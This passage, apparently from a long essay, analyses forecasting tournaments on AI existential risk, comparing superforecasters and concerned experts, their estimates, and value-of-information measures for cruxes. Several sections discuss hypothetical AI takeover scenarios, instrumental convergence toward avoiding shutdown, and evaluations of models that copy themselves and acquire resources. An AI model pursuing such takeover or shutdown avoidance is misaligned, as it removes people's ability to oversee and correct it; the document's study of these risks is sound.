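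Damien Laird, another participant, blamed the format. He had often changed his mind in conversation, but doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. During the tournament he kept wanting to set up calls and a chat server to examine people's assumptions, though he recognised that these would have been hard to organise and harder to analyse. McCluskey, who dealt with Laird during the tournament, found him more competent and diligent than most of the superforecasters, so Laird wasn't excusing his own lack of effort.

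Other participants described fading engagement. By the time experts and superforecasters met, they had been working for months and were no longer required to post. One person reported that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. These anecdotes come from a few teams and don't show how common such answers were. A few absurd answers also usually have little effect on a median.

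People on both sides complained that the other side hadn't done enough reading. One sceptical participant thought most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious critics such as Quintin Pope, later a winner of Open Philanthropy's contest.

The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. A reader suspected that the experts had anchored on these, meaning that they stayed close to a number they had just seen. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% also suspected anchoring, because he thought people treated Ord's 10% as the most alarming respectable opinion and didn't want to look crazier than that. The organisers found a similar effect among the public. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when they asked for percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they asked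 for odds and gave different examples. One member of their staff expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but the organisers hadn't tested that.

Karger conceded that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, but he didn't accept that poor engagement explained the deadlock. He argued that critics can make this complaint about any such project, and that they ought to say how much engagement would be enough. He saw no evidence that people would agree after 1,000 hours. He relied mainly on a 2023 follow-up, limited to AI, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran partly to test these objections.

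### Awkward for both sides

The superforecasters had excellent records, months of access to the experts and a financial reason to take the exercise seriously, but they put the risk of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the experts' figure. This is evidence against the claim, often made by people worried about AI, that outsiders dismissed the danger because they hadn't heard the arguments. Alexander's objection may explain some of the gap but can't easily explain all of it. Because so many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a critic could also reasonably say that their 3% estimate partly reflected one community's beliefs.

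Yet the superforecasters' estimates gave little support to the view that the AI risk community had talked itself into a fantasy. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is five times the risk they saw from nuclear weapons. The experts' refusal to change their forecasts is good evidence of groupthink only if the superforecasters' refusal is too. The superforecasters were a close-knit group with shared habits of thought, and their success on short-term questions gave them a reason to trust those habits on questions about 2100, where nobody had tested them.

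The choice between the two groups' forecasts can determine what a funder should do. Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, used the tournament's pandemic forecasts to ask whether speeding up science would do more good than harm, since it could also bring engineered pandemics sooner. With the experts' forecasts, speeding up science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters, a clear case of someone at the movement's largest funder preferring outsiders' forecasts to specialists', though he was writing in a personal capacity and about biology.

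## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The 2022 tournament left open whether experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI because they had hardly engaged with each other. In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started a smaller project to find out. It had 22 participants and one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half thought this very unlikely and half thought it fairly likely, and they spent eight weeks arguing about it with help from moderators. FRI released its findings on 11 March 2024, along with a forum summary by Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. A peer-reviewed article, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

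For this project, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse meant either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its size in 2022.

### Two groups chosen to disagree

FRI drew the skeptic group from the tournament, inviting 11 people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and who stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted 11 people who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first names. FRI then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject, including people from the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several members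 of the concerned group also had strong public records in short-term forecasting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's most pessimistic figures, blamed the project's failure to change minds on the funder's choice of experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #55*, quotes his complaint that nobody from MIRI took part. Yudkowsky imagined a superforecaster asking how an AI system could kill everyone. Someone from MIRI would answer that it could release engineered bacteria, or build so many factories that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Yudkowsky thought people close to Open Philanthropy avoided such answers to look respectable, and that the superforecasters were right to reject the weaker argument they heard as a result.

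Yudkowsky admitted he was guessing about what had happened, and his guess doesn't fit the discussions very well. One concerned participant quoted his well-known line that an AI system needn't hate you to find another use for your atoms. Another argued that a system hostile enough to kill most people would probably kill the rest too, whether to seize energy and materials, to remove a nuisance, or as a side effect of huge building projects. The group's estimates also went as high as 65%. Scott Alexander, by contrast, took the funder's involvement as a sign that the experts were good.

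In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s summary, other readers debated what the skeptics' refusal to change their minds showed. A superforecaster who had worked on the tournament but not on this project thought it was a bad sign for the worried side. He wrote that if careful people with good records spend many hours on a long, informal argument and still find it weak, it probably is weak. A participant objected that FRI had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed, so failing to convince them was very different from failing to convince a random sample. The superforecaster replied that the tournament hadn't selected its superforecasters for skepticism, and they hadn't changed their minds either.

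That reply is good because the two exercises together are stronger evidence than either alone. One of the two experts in the skeptic group added that people chosen for low estimates could still have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. But the same reasoning applies to the concerned group, which FRI also chose for its opinions. An argument for complacency that fails to reassure 11 worried researchers might be weak too.

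### Eight weeks of calls and comments

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, might change their minds. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the discussion took place on a forum built for the project, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. The calls and the narrower subject addressed complaints that Damien Laird and Peter McCluskey had made about the tournament.

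FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

Part of this difference came from FRI's plan. Before the project began, it asked the skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

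FRI describes nothing equivalent for the concerned group, whose members had the calls and the forum but no reading list of sceptical work and no sessions with economists, machine learning researchers or others who thought the danger exaggerated. This was understandable, because Alexander and others had complained that the tournament's superforecasters didn't know the case for AI risk, while AI safety researchers had presumably met the usual objections many times.

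But FRI had also heard the opposite suspicion, that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their worldview and too little with thoughtful sceptics. One sceptic, whom FRI gave the alias Blake, wrote in the final survey that the concerned group spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". This is very close to the charge of groupthink, and the project wasn't as good a test of it, because it gives fairly good evidence of what happens when sceptics study the case for AI risk but much weaker evidence of what happens when worried people study the case against.

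### What happened to the forecasts

The table gives each group's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Time | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

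The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points, while their mean fell. The ratio of the concerned group's mean to the skeptics' mean barely changed, going from about 53 to 52.

The medians leave out much of the variation in the estimates. The most worried skeptic started at 3%, close to the 4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group. Within the skeptic group, the highest initial estimate was 30 million times the lowest. When comparing very small probabilities, it is hard to know whether a difference reflects real disagreement or just an arbitrary choice of how many zeros to write.

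Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

### How much of the change came from the discussion

The project ran just after the release of GPT-4, as politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six people who became less worried cited this political and public response as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more achievable, and mentioned a recent public statement by leading figures in the field. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly featured in their original reasoning.

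These three changes add up to 38 percentage points, about three-quarters of the concerned group's total reduction. Most of that came from the fall from 60% to 30%. One or two people can also shift the median in a group of 11, because it is the sixth-highest estimate.

Of the other three people who lowered their estimates, one did so after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe, as FRI defined it, to an AI takeover that wouldn't meet the definition, so the lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that person became less worried. The third gave no reason.

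Only one reduction, the one about extinct species, seems to have come from studying the question more closely. The person who gave no reason might be a second case. The person who thought harder about regulation might be a third, because the skeptics kept insisting that society would respond to the danger, and hearing this could have led that person to reconsider something they had neglected. The effects of news and discussion are hard to separate here, and FRI had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring but didn't take part in the project. The discussion may have changed a few minds a little, but there is no good evidence that it brought the groups together.

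The 2023 collaboration's result was poor even by the modest standards of adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of this last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Kahneman's remark that people don't change their minds is therefore too strong, though few of these scholars abandoned their original theory.

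The comparison isn't entirely fair to FRI. The survey included only people who had completed a collaboration, so it leaves out projects that fell apart. Scholars in adversarial collaborations can also usually run an experiment to test their claims, but nobody can do that for forecasts about the year 2100.

### Could each side explain the other?

FRI tested whether the two groups' disagreement was a misunderstanding that better explanations might resolve. In the final survey, it asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

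Many of the two groups' answers matched. A skeptic with the alias Gus named "the difficulty of killing everybody" as a reason for low estimates. Zoe, a concerned participant, gave the skeptics credit for the same point and added that an AI system would probably have to want everyone dead. Teshi, also in the concerned group, called the leading AI companies reckless for neglecting simple safety measures within their power. Kim, a skeptic, gave the same argument on the concerned group's behalf, writing that even if people could deploy advanced AI safely, they wouldn't, "because they aren't".

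Some skeptics could even imitate their opponents' irritation. One of the concerned group's main arguments is instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Blake, a skeptic speaking for the concerned group, wrote that "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", the skeptics had given no convincing reason to ignore this argument.

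Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. That is probably right, but the test was easy. Participants' answers were often only a phrase long, and they wrote them after hearing the arguments repeated for eight weeks. FRI's own staff judged the matches. A harder test would have mixed real arguments with imitations and asked neutral readers to tell them apart.

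The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the concerned group's case begins with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and some of them look unlikely. A reader of the institute's post noticed that this argument is missing from the summary of what the skeptics wrote on the group's behalf. The omission matters because the skeptics argued almost the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Someone who assumes survival will multiply the probabilities of several disasters and get a small chance of extinction, while someone who assumes failure will multiply the probabilities of several successes and get a small chance of survival. The skeptics could repeat most of their opponents' points without mentioning this difference in starting point.

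The concerned group's account of the skeptics' case also had gaps. The skeptics argued that there was little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone. Neither point was among the main themes FRI found in that account, although a few individuals mentioned the time it takes to bring new technology into the economy. The skeptics also attributed to the concerned group an argument its members seldom used, that a danger this extreme calls for caution even if it is unlikely.

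Most participants were satisfied with the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got basic facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks to reach. They describe their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

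Some readers still doubted that the skeptics had understood the subject. One commenter found their arguments so unconvincing that he suspected they hadn't thought deeply enough. Another replied that he had spent hundreds of hours on the subject and thought the skeptics' points were pretty good. A person who treats disagreement as proof that the other side hasn't done the reading can't learn from a well-read opponent.

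### What counts as a catastrophe

The most detailed objection to the project was about its definition of existential catastrophe. A commenter named Ryan estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI. He mainly feared an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which the definition excluded, as the tournament's had.

In one of Ryan's scenarios, AI systems seize power by force and kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, but leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, AI systems gain control of an AI company, partner with a powerful country and slowly become its real rulers. By the time they no longer need human allies, they are so strong that killing people would serve no purpose. The world economy grows quickly in both scenarios and the population never falls below a million, so neither would count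 as a catastrophe under FRI's definition. Ryan conceded that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions are, since everyone alive could still have a comfortable life.

FRI replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. It interviewed several experts but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether such a loss had occurred. Its worried advisers had thought that extinction and permanent collapse would cover enough of what they feared. As a check, FRI had also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics.

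With the 60% threshold used in this check, the skeptics' median was about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe, and the ratio between the groups fell from 167 to 32. The definition therefore matters, but the remaining gap shows that the dispute wasn't only about whether a few people would survive in remote places. The check doesn't address Ryan's main point, because a takeover that spares most people would still not be counted. At least one concerned participant had moved probability from catastrophe to takeover, so the definition also made that person look more reassured than they were.

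The definition gave the funder, Open Philanthropy, another role. AI would count as the cause of a catastrophe only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without advances in AI after 2022. Half of the panel would work on global health and half on long-run risks. No panel will ever score a forecast about a million-year collapse, so the panel's purpose was to define the terms. Still, Open Philanthropy was already paying for the project, suggesting worried participants and recommending the skeptics' reading, and the rules could easily have specified an outside panel. Whatever influence the funder had, it didn't persuade the skeptics.

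### Agreement about the long run

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of outcomes and a longer period, and found that the groups had a lot in common. Both expected someone to develop "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%, so the skeptics weren't relying on the idea that AI would remain weak.

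FRI then asked about a set of very bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI (whether intended by people, intended by the AI system or accidental), the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30%. The table shows when each group expected them.

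| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are separate medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100%.)

The concerned group thought the risk would mostly be over after this century, while the skeptics thought the danger would last for centuries. Even the skeptics' estimate for this century, 7.6%, is about 60 times their final estimate for existential catastrophe. The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about one outcome, giving a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

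The groups disagreed most about whether AI would kill everyone this century without human misuse. The concerned group put the chance that an AI system would do so intentionally at 12%, and the skeptics put it at 0.02%. Their estimates for accidental extinction were 3% and 0.01%. They were much closer on extinction through deliberate human misuse, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

Several skeptics disliked their label. Blake put the word "concerned" in scare quotes and pointed out that skeptics worried about AI too. Another skeptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies just as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. These skeptics therefore offer little support for the accusation that the AI risk community is inventing the danger, though they had good reasons to make it if they believed it.

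The agreement over a thousand years is easy to exaggerate. Almost any serious danger looks more likely over a longer period and with a broader definition, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead. Many participants stressed how unsure they were. The medians also hide some of the disagreement, since at least three-quarters of the concerned group put the chance of avoiding all these outcomes below the skeptics' median of 70%. And the difference between a 35% and a 7.6% chance of disaster this century matters a lot to a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety now.

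### 2045 or 2450

FRI asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

The skeptics expected AI to beat people at nearly all mental work by 2100 but not to take over for another 350 years, and they gave several reasons for the gap. Some important tasks might still need people even if AI could do 95% of the work, as had happened with self-driving cars. AI systems might master thinking long before the physical work they would need to control resources. They might also run out of useful data to learn from. And people might decide not to use powerful AI widely because of its cost or its dangers. The median skeptic saw a 20.4%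 chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide use, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Alexander found the date baffling. If humans were still collectively more powerful than AI in 2450, he wrote, he would assume that a world war had driven everyone back into caves. Yudkowsky treated the date as proof that the concerned group couldn't talk its opponents out of even an absurd belief.

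Ted Sanders, one of the skeptics, had entered Open Philanthropy's contest with a very low estimate for AGI by 2043. He defended the skeptics' answer of 2450, arguing that the question set a very high bar because AI would need as much power over people as people have over chimpanzees. He added that progress might slow down, researchers might make AI safe, regulation might work, or wars might set technology back. He thought 2450 was easier to defend than 2045, and he reported that the figure came out of an odd averaging process. Mowshowitz revised his account after hearing from Sanders. He agreed that the wording made the skeptics' answer more reasonable, but thought that anyone who held their view ought to say "never" instead of naming a distant year.

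The wording caused other problems. Ryan asked whether the question covered a world where people choose to follow AI advisers who really serve their interests, or one where people gradually turn themselves into machines. FRI admitted that the wording allowed for the first and was unclear about the second, and some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad. According to Sanders, FRI never asked the skeptics for the date again. The 2450 figure therefore shows how differently the two groups pictured the future, but not whether the skeptics kept that picture after hearing the arguments against it.

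## What would have changed their minds, and why so little did

The 2023 collaboration was partly a search for cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues preferred ones that events would settle by 2030. A list of cruxes helps judge the charge of groupthink, because people who have stopped weighing evidence should struggle to say what evidence would change their minds. If they do name some, others can hold them to it later.

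### From 250 ideas to four detailed questions

Participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, staff picked about 11 of the most promising and turned them into forecasting questions, 33 in all. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on each of these "flash" forecasts. FRI also wrote four detailed questions, on which participants spent about an hour each and explained their reasoning:

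- Will evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down?
- Will AI cause two disasters within three years, the second about ten times worse than the first?
- Will the US government adopt at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies?
- Will the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year?

The first three had a deadline of 2030 and the last a deadline of 2070.

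For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. FRI combined these with each participant's current estimate of the risk to calculate the probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen. This works because a consistent person's current estimate equals the average of their estimates for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. Someone at 10% who gives an event a 50% chance, and would go to 15% if it happened, must expect to go to 5% if it didn't. FRI excluded 13 answers, 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

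### Measuring what an answer is worth

An event can be a poor crux because it is very unlikely or because it would hardly change anyone's estimate. Value of information (VOI) takes both into account. Let U stand for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and C for the crux event. The formula first needs a measure, K, of how far a new probability is from an old one:

K(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

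Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It comes from a way of scoring forecasts that takes the logarithm (here to base 10) of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. K is the improvement in score that someone should expect from replacing the old estimate with the new one, if the new one is right. VOI is the average of K over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U))

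FRI preferred logarithms to percentage points because many skeptics gave very low estimates, and FRI thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with two imaginary participants, each of whom gives a crux a 20% chance of happening.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
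| Estimate if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected size of the change | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum VOI | about 5% | about 9.5% |

The concerned participant's two possible estimates average out at 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which is their current estimate. They are certain to change it, but the possible rise and fall cancel out on average. They have a 20% chance of lowering it by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of raising it by 4.7 points, so the expected size of the change, regardless of direction, is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points. The same calculation for the skeptic gives 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 points.

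The last row compares each crux with a perfect one, an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause the catastrophe. A skeptic at 1% has little uncertainty to begin with, so their crux settles a larger share of it even though it moves their estimate much less. In the real results, at least half of each group had some question on the list that was about as informative to them as the cruxes in these examples.

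Other questions had no value of information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the risk from AI at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that AI would play a part in most of the worst cyberattacks before 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve's estimate of the risk would still be 3% if both happened, so the question's value of information is zero.

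Six of the flash questions had zero value for the median person in both groups. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release. Poor wording may explain some of these results. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, yet two of the six questions were about it. One participant complained that the answer to one of them depended entirely on who was judging.

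### Why a skeptic can't expect to change much

Under the averaging rule, someone with a very low estimate can't consider a large increase likely. Suppose a person at 0.1% thinks there is a probability p that their estimate will rise to 1% or higher. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be at least p × 1%. That average has to equal 0.1%, so p can't be more than 10%. By the same reasoning, this person can't give more than a 0.5% chance to reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

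The rule limits downward changes much less. Someone at 25% could consistently expect a 75% chance of falling to 0.1%, provided they expected to become almost certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases. Any consistent person with estimates as low as the skeptics' would expect only small changes, so expecting them is not evidence of a closed mind. The rule can't show whether the skeptics' low starting estimates were right.

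During the project, one skeptic realized that anyone who expects to raise an estimate later has a reason to raise it now. This person had started with a risk estimate of one in 100 million and wondered, on a call, how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change that number. The chance seemed to be about 50%, and the change would almost certainly be upwards, so the skeptic multiplied the estimate by ten. Further changes took it to one in a million, the last of them made with "very little in the way of logic". Argument did change this person's mind, but by far too little to affect the group's median.

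### The best shared crux

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two people should expect an answer to bring them together. FRI adds K in both directions to get the gap between their estimates a and b:

Gap = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

VOD = gap now − [p × gap if C happens + (1 − p) × gap if it doesn't]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, which FRI calculates from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more.

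In FRI's illustration, Alice is 99% sure that someone will build AGI and Bob is 99% sure that nobody will. Both think AGI would bring a 60% chance of doom, so Alice puts the chance of doom at 60% and Bob at 1%, a gap of 1.28 on this scale. If AGI arrives, the gap disappears. If it doesn't, the gap grows to about 1.5, because Bob becomes even less worried. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so the expected gap is about 0.77 and the VOD is about 0.5.

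Nothing in the real project came close to that. The best shared crux was the detailed question about evaluators. It named ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but a similar group's findings would also count. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find the abilities by the end of 2030, and the median skeptic gave 1%. FRI measured the VOD for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, and Blake and Yael were the middle pair.

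| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability for this pair is 22%. On FRI's logarithmic scale, learning the answer should reduce their disagreement by 5.35%, which FRI translates into about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. Averaging the percentage-point gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

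Yael and Blake should expect this small convergence only because evaluators will probably find nothing, which would make Yael less worried and so closer to Blake. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael's worry would rise a lot and Blake's hardly at all, so they would disagree more than before.

The expected convergence also depends on whose forecast of the event one uses. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's forecast of 31.5%, but shrinks to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. If two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer, because each expects their estimate to stay the same on average. A good shared crux therefore has to be a near-term event whose likelihood they disagree about. On most of the questions, the two sides either made similar forecasts or wouldn't have changed their estimates much.

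The question did better for some other pairs. One or the other of its two versions was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121, and the runner-up was best for only seven. The question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Riley, a concerned participant who gave the event a 55% chance, and Flint, a skeptic who gave it 1%. But members of the concerned group disagreed about what a positive result would mean. One would add ten points to their estimate because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would be slightly reassured that people were testing AI well enough to catch the problem.

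The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities. That tenfold rise adds little to the question's value of information (VOI) under the skeptics' own forecasts, because they thought the event so unlikely. When FRI recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's forecasts of the event, the median was about 120 times higher. If the concerned group was right about the next few years, the skeptics would be far more surprised than they expected.

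*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a forum post complaining that forecasters publish numbers without reasons, credits FRI with doing better than others but says its cruxes still don't help the author update a model of the world. The complaint is fair for the flash forecasts, which came with only brief explanations. For the detailed questions, participants' reasons are often more useful than the scores. Knowing that two worried people would react to the same test result in opposite ways helps a reader more than knowing that its VOD is 0.018.

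### What each side was waiting for

The table gives the value of some of the questions to the median member of each group, as a share of the most that person could learn from any question. All the questions in the table have a deadline of 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
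| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology capable of human extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The concerned group was waiting mainly for news about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If experts chosen by that group agreed on a theoretical solution, its median would fall to 2%. The skeptics also gave this a 5% chance, but it wouldn't change their median. They were watching for weapons that could kill everyone and for AI systems that visibly misbehaved, for instance by swinging an election on their own initiative. This fits their argument that extinction is hard to bring about and that nobody had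 shown AI systems wanting to cause it.

No event on the list would have raised the median skeptic's estimate above about 1.5%, still far below the concerned group's. That includes two AI disasters that killed over 100,000 people between them or did billions of dollars of damage. But FRI asked about each event separately, so we don't know how far several together would move a skeptic. Someone who would go to 1% after any one of them might go much higher after three.

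Participants would draw opposite conclusions from rapid economic growth. Whether there would be a year of 15% growth by 2070 was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum, though it was too distant to count as a short-term crux. The median concerned participant gave it a 43% chance, compared with 2% for the median skeptic. If it happened, ten people across both groups would become more worried, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

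### When your own side changes its mind

Each group's most valuable short-term question was whether people its members already trusted would change their estimates. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. If the median estimate among superforecasters from the 2022 tournament reached 5%, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%.

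A critic could take this as an admission of conformity, since both groups seem to say they will change their minds when their friends do. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people may defer to their peers, but think it more likely that participants saw a peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information. If someone whose reasoning you trust has become much less worried by 2030, something has probably happened that would reassure you too. The forecasts can't show which explanation is right, and FRI left that question for later research.

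The innocent explanation has support that doesn't depend on trust. Most of the other questions were about a single event, such as a war or a law, whereas a group's opinion in 2030 will reflect everything its members have learned since 2023. Even a very independent person should therefore find that opinion more informative than most single events.

Each group cared much less about the other's experts, which looks more like tribalism. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, explained that these researchers thought very differently, and said "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating". For the typical pair, this question would widen the disagreement more than any other. Riley's estimate of 30% would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to nearly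 34% if they didn't, while Claire, a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way.

But the design of the questions exaggerates the effect. Each one asked whether a group would move towards the other side's view. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% can hardly lower it when worried researchers become less worried, and already thought those researchers worried too much. Likewise, a concerned participant would be less surprised than a skeptic to see superforecasters become more worried. To separate trust from surprise, FRI would have had to ask both skeptics and concerned participants about the same experts moving in either direction.

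A few participants did defer to others during the project. One skeptic doubled an estimate because most people's were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Another raised part of an estimate after talking with someone and hearing that a particular person was more worried than expected. Both also lowered their estimates at other times and finished below where they had started. Their deference moved them towards people who were more worried, so it didn't protect their own group's consensus.

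### Stated cruxes and real ones

People may not know what would change their minds. Members of the concerned group often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. Their median estimate would be 20% if the US government carried out at least four of the 12 proposals, and about 23% otherwise. Yet most of the group's total reduction came from the three members who cited the political and public response to AI that spring. FRI listed this inconsistency among the project's limitations.

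The answers also changed when people thought for longer. In the flash version of the question about two growing disasters, the concerned group's median rose to 37% if the disasters happened, but in the hour-long version it fell to 17%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

Rosenberg and colleagues warn that nobody knows how accurate these conditional forecasts are. To test how much the rankings depended on which 11 people were in each group, they recalculated the scores using many random samples of the participants. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters outscored each of its rivals in about 75% of the samples, but much of the order below it was noise. The finding that no single short-term question would settle much of the disagreement is more secure than the ranking, though FRI admits that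 it may have missed the best questions.

### Why so little changed

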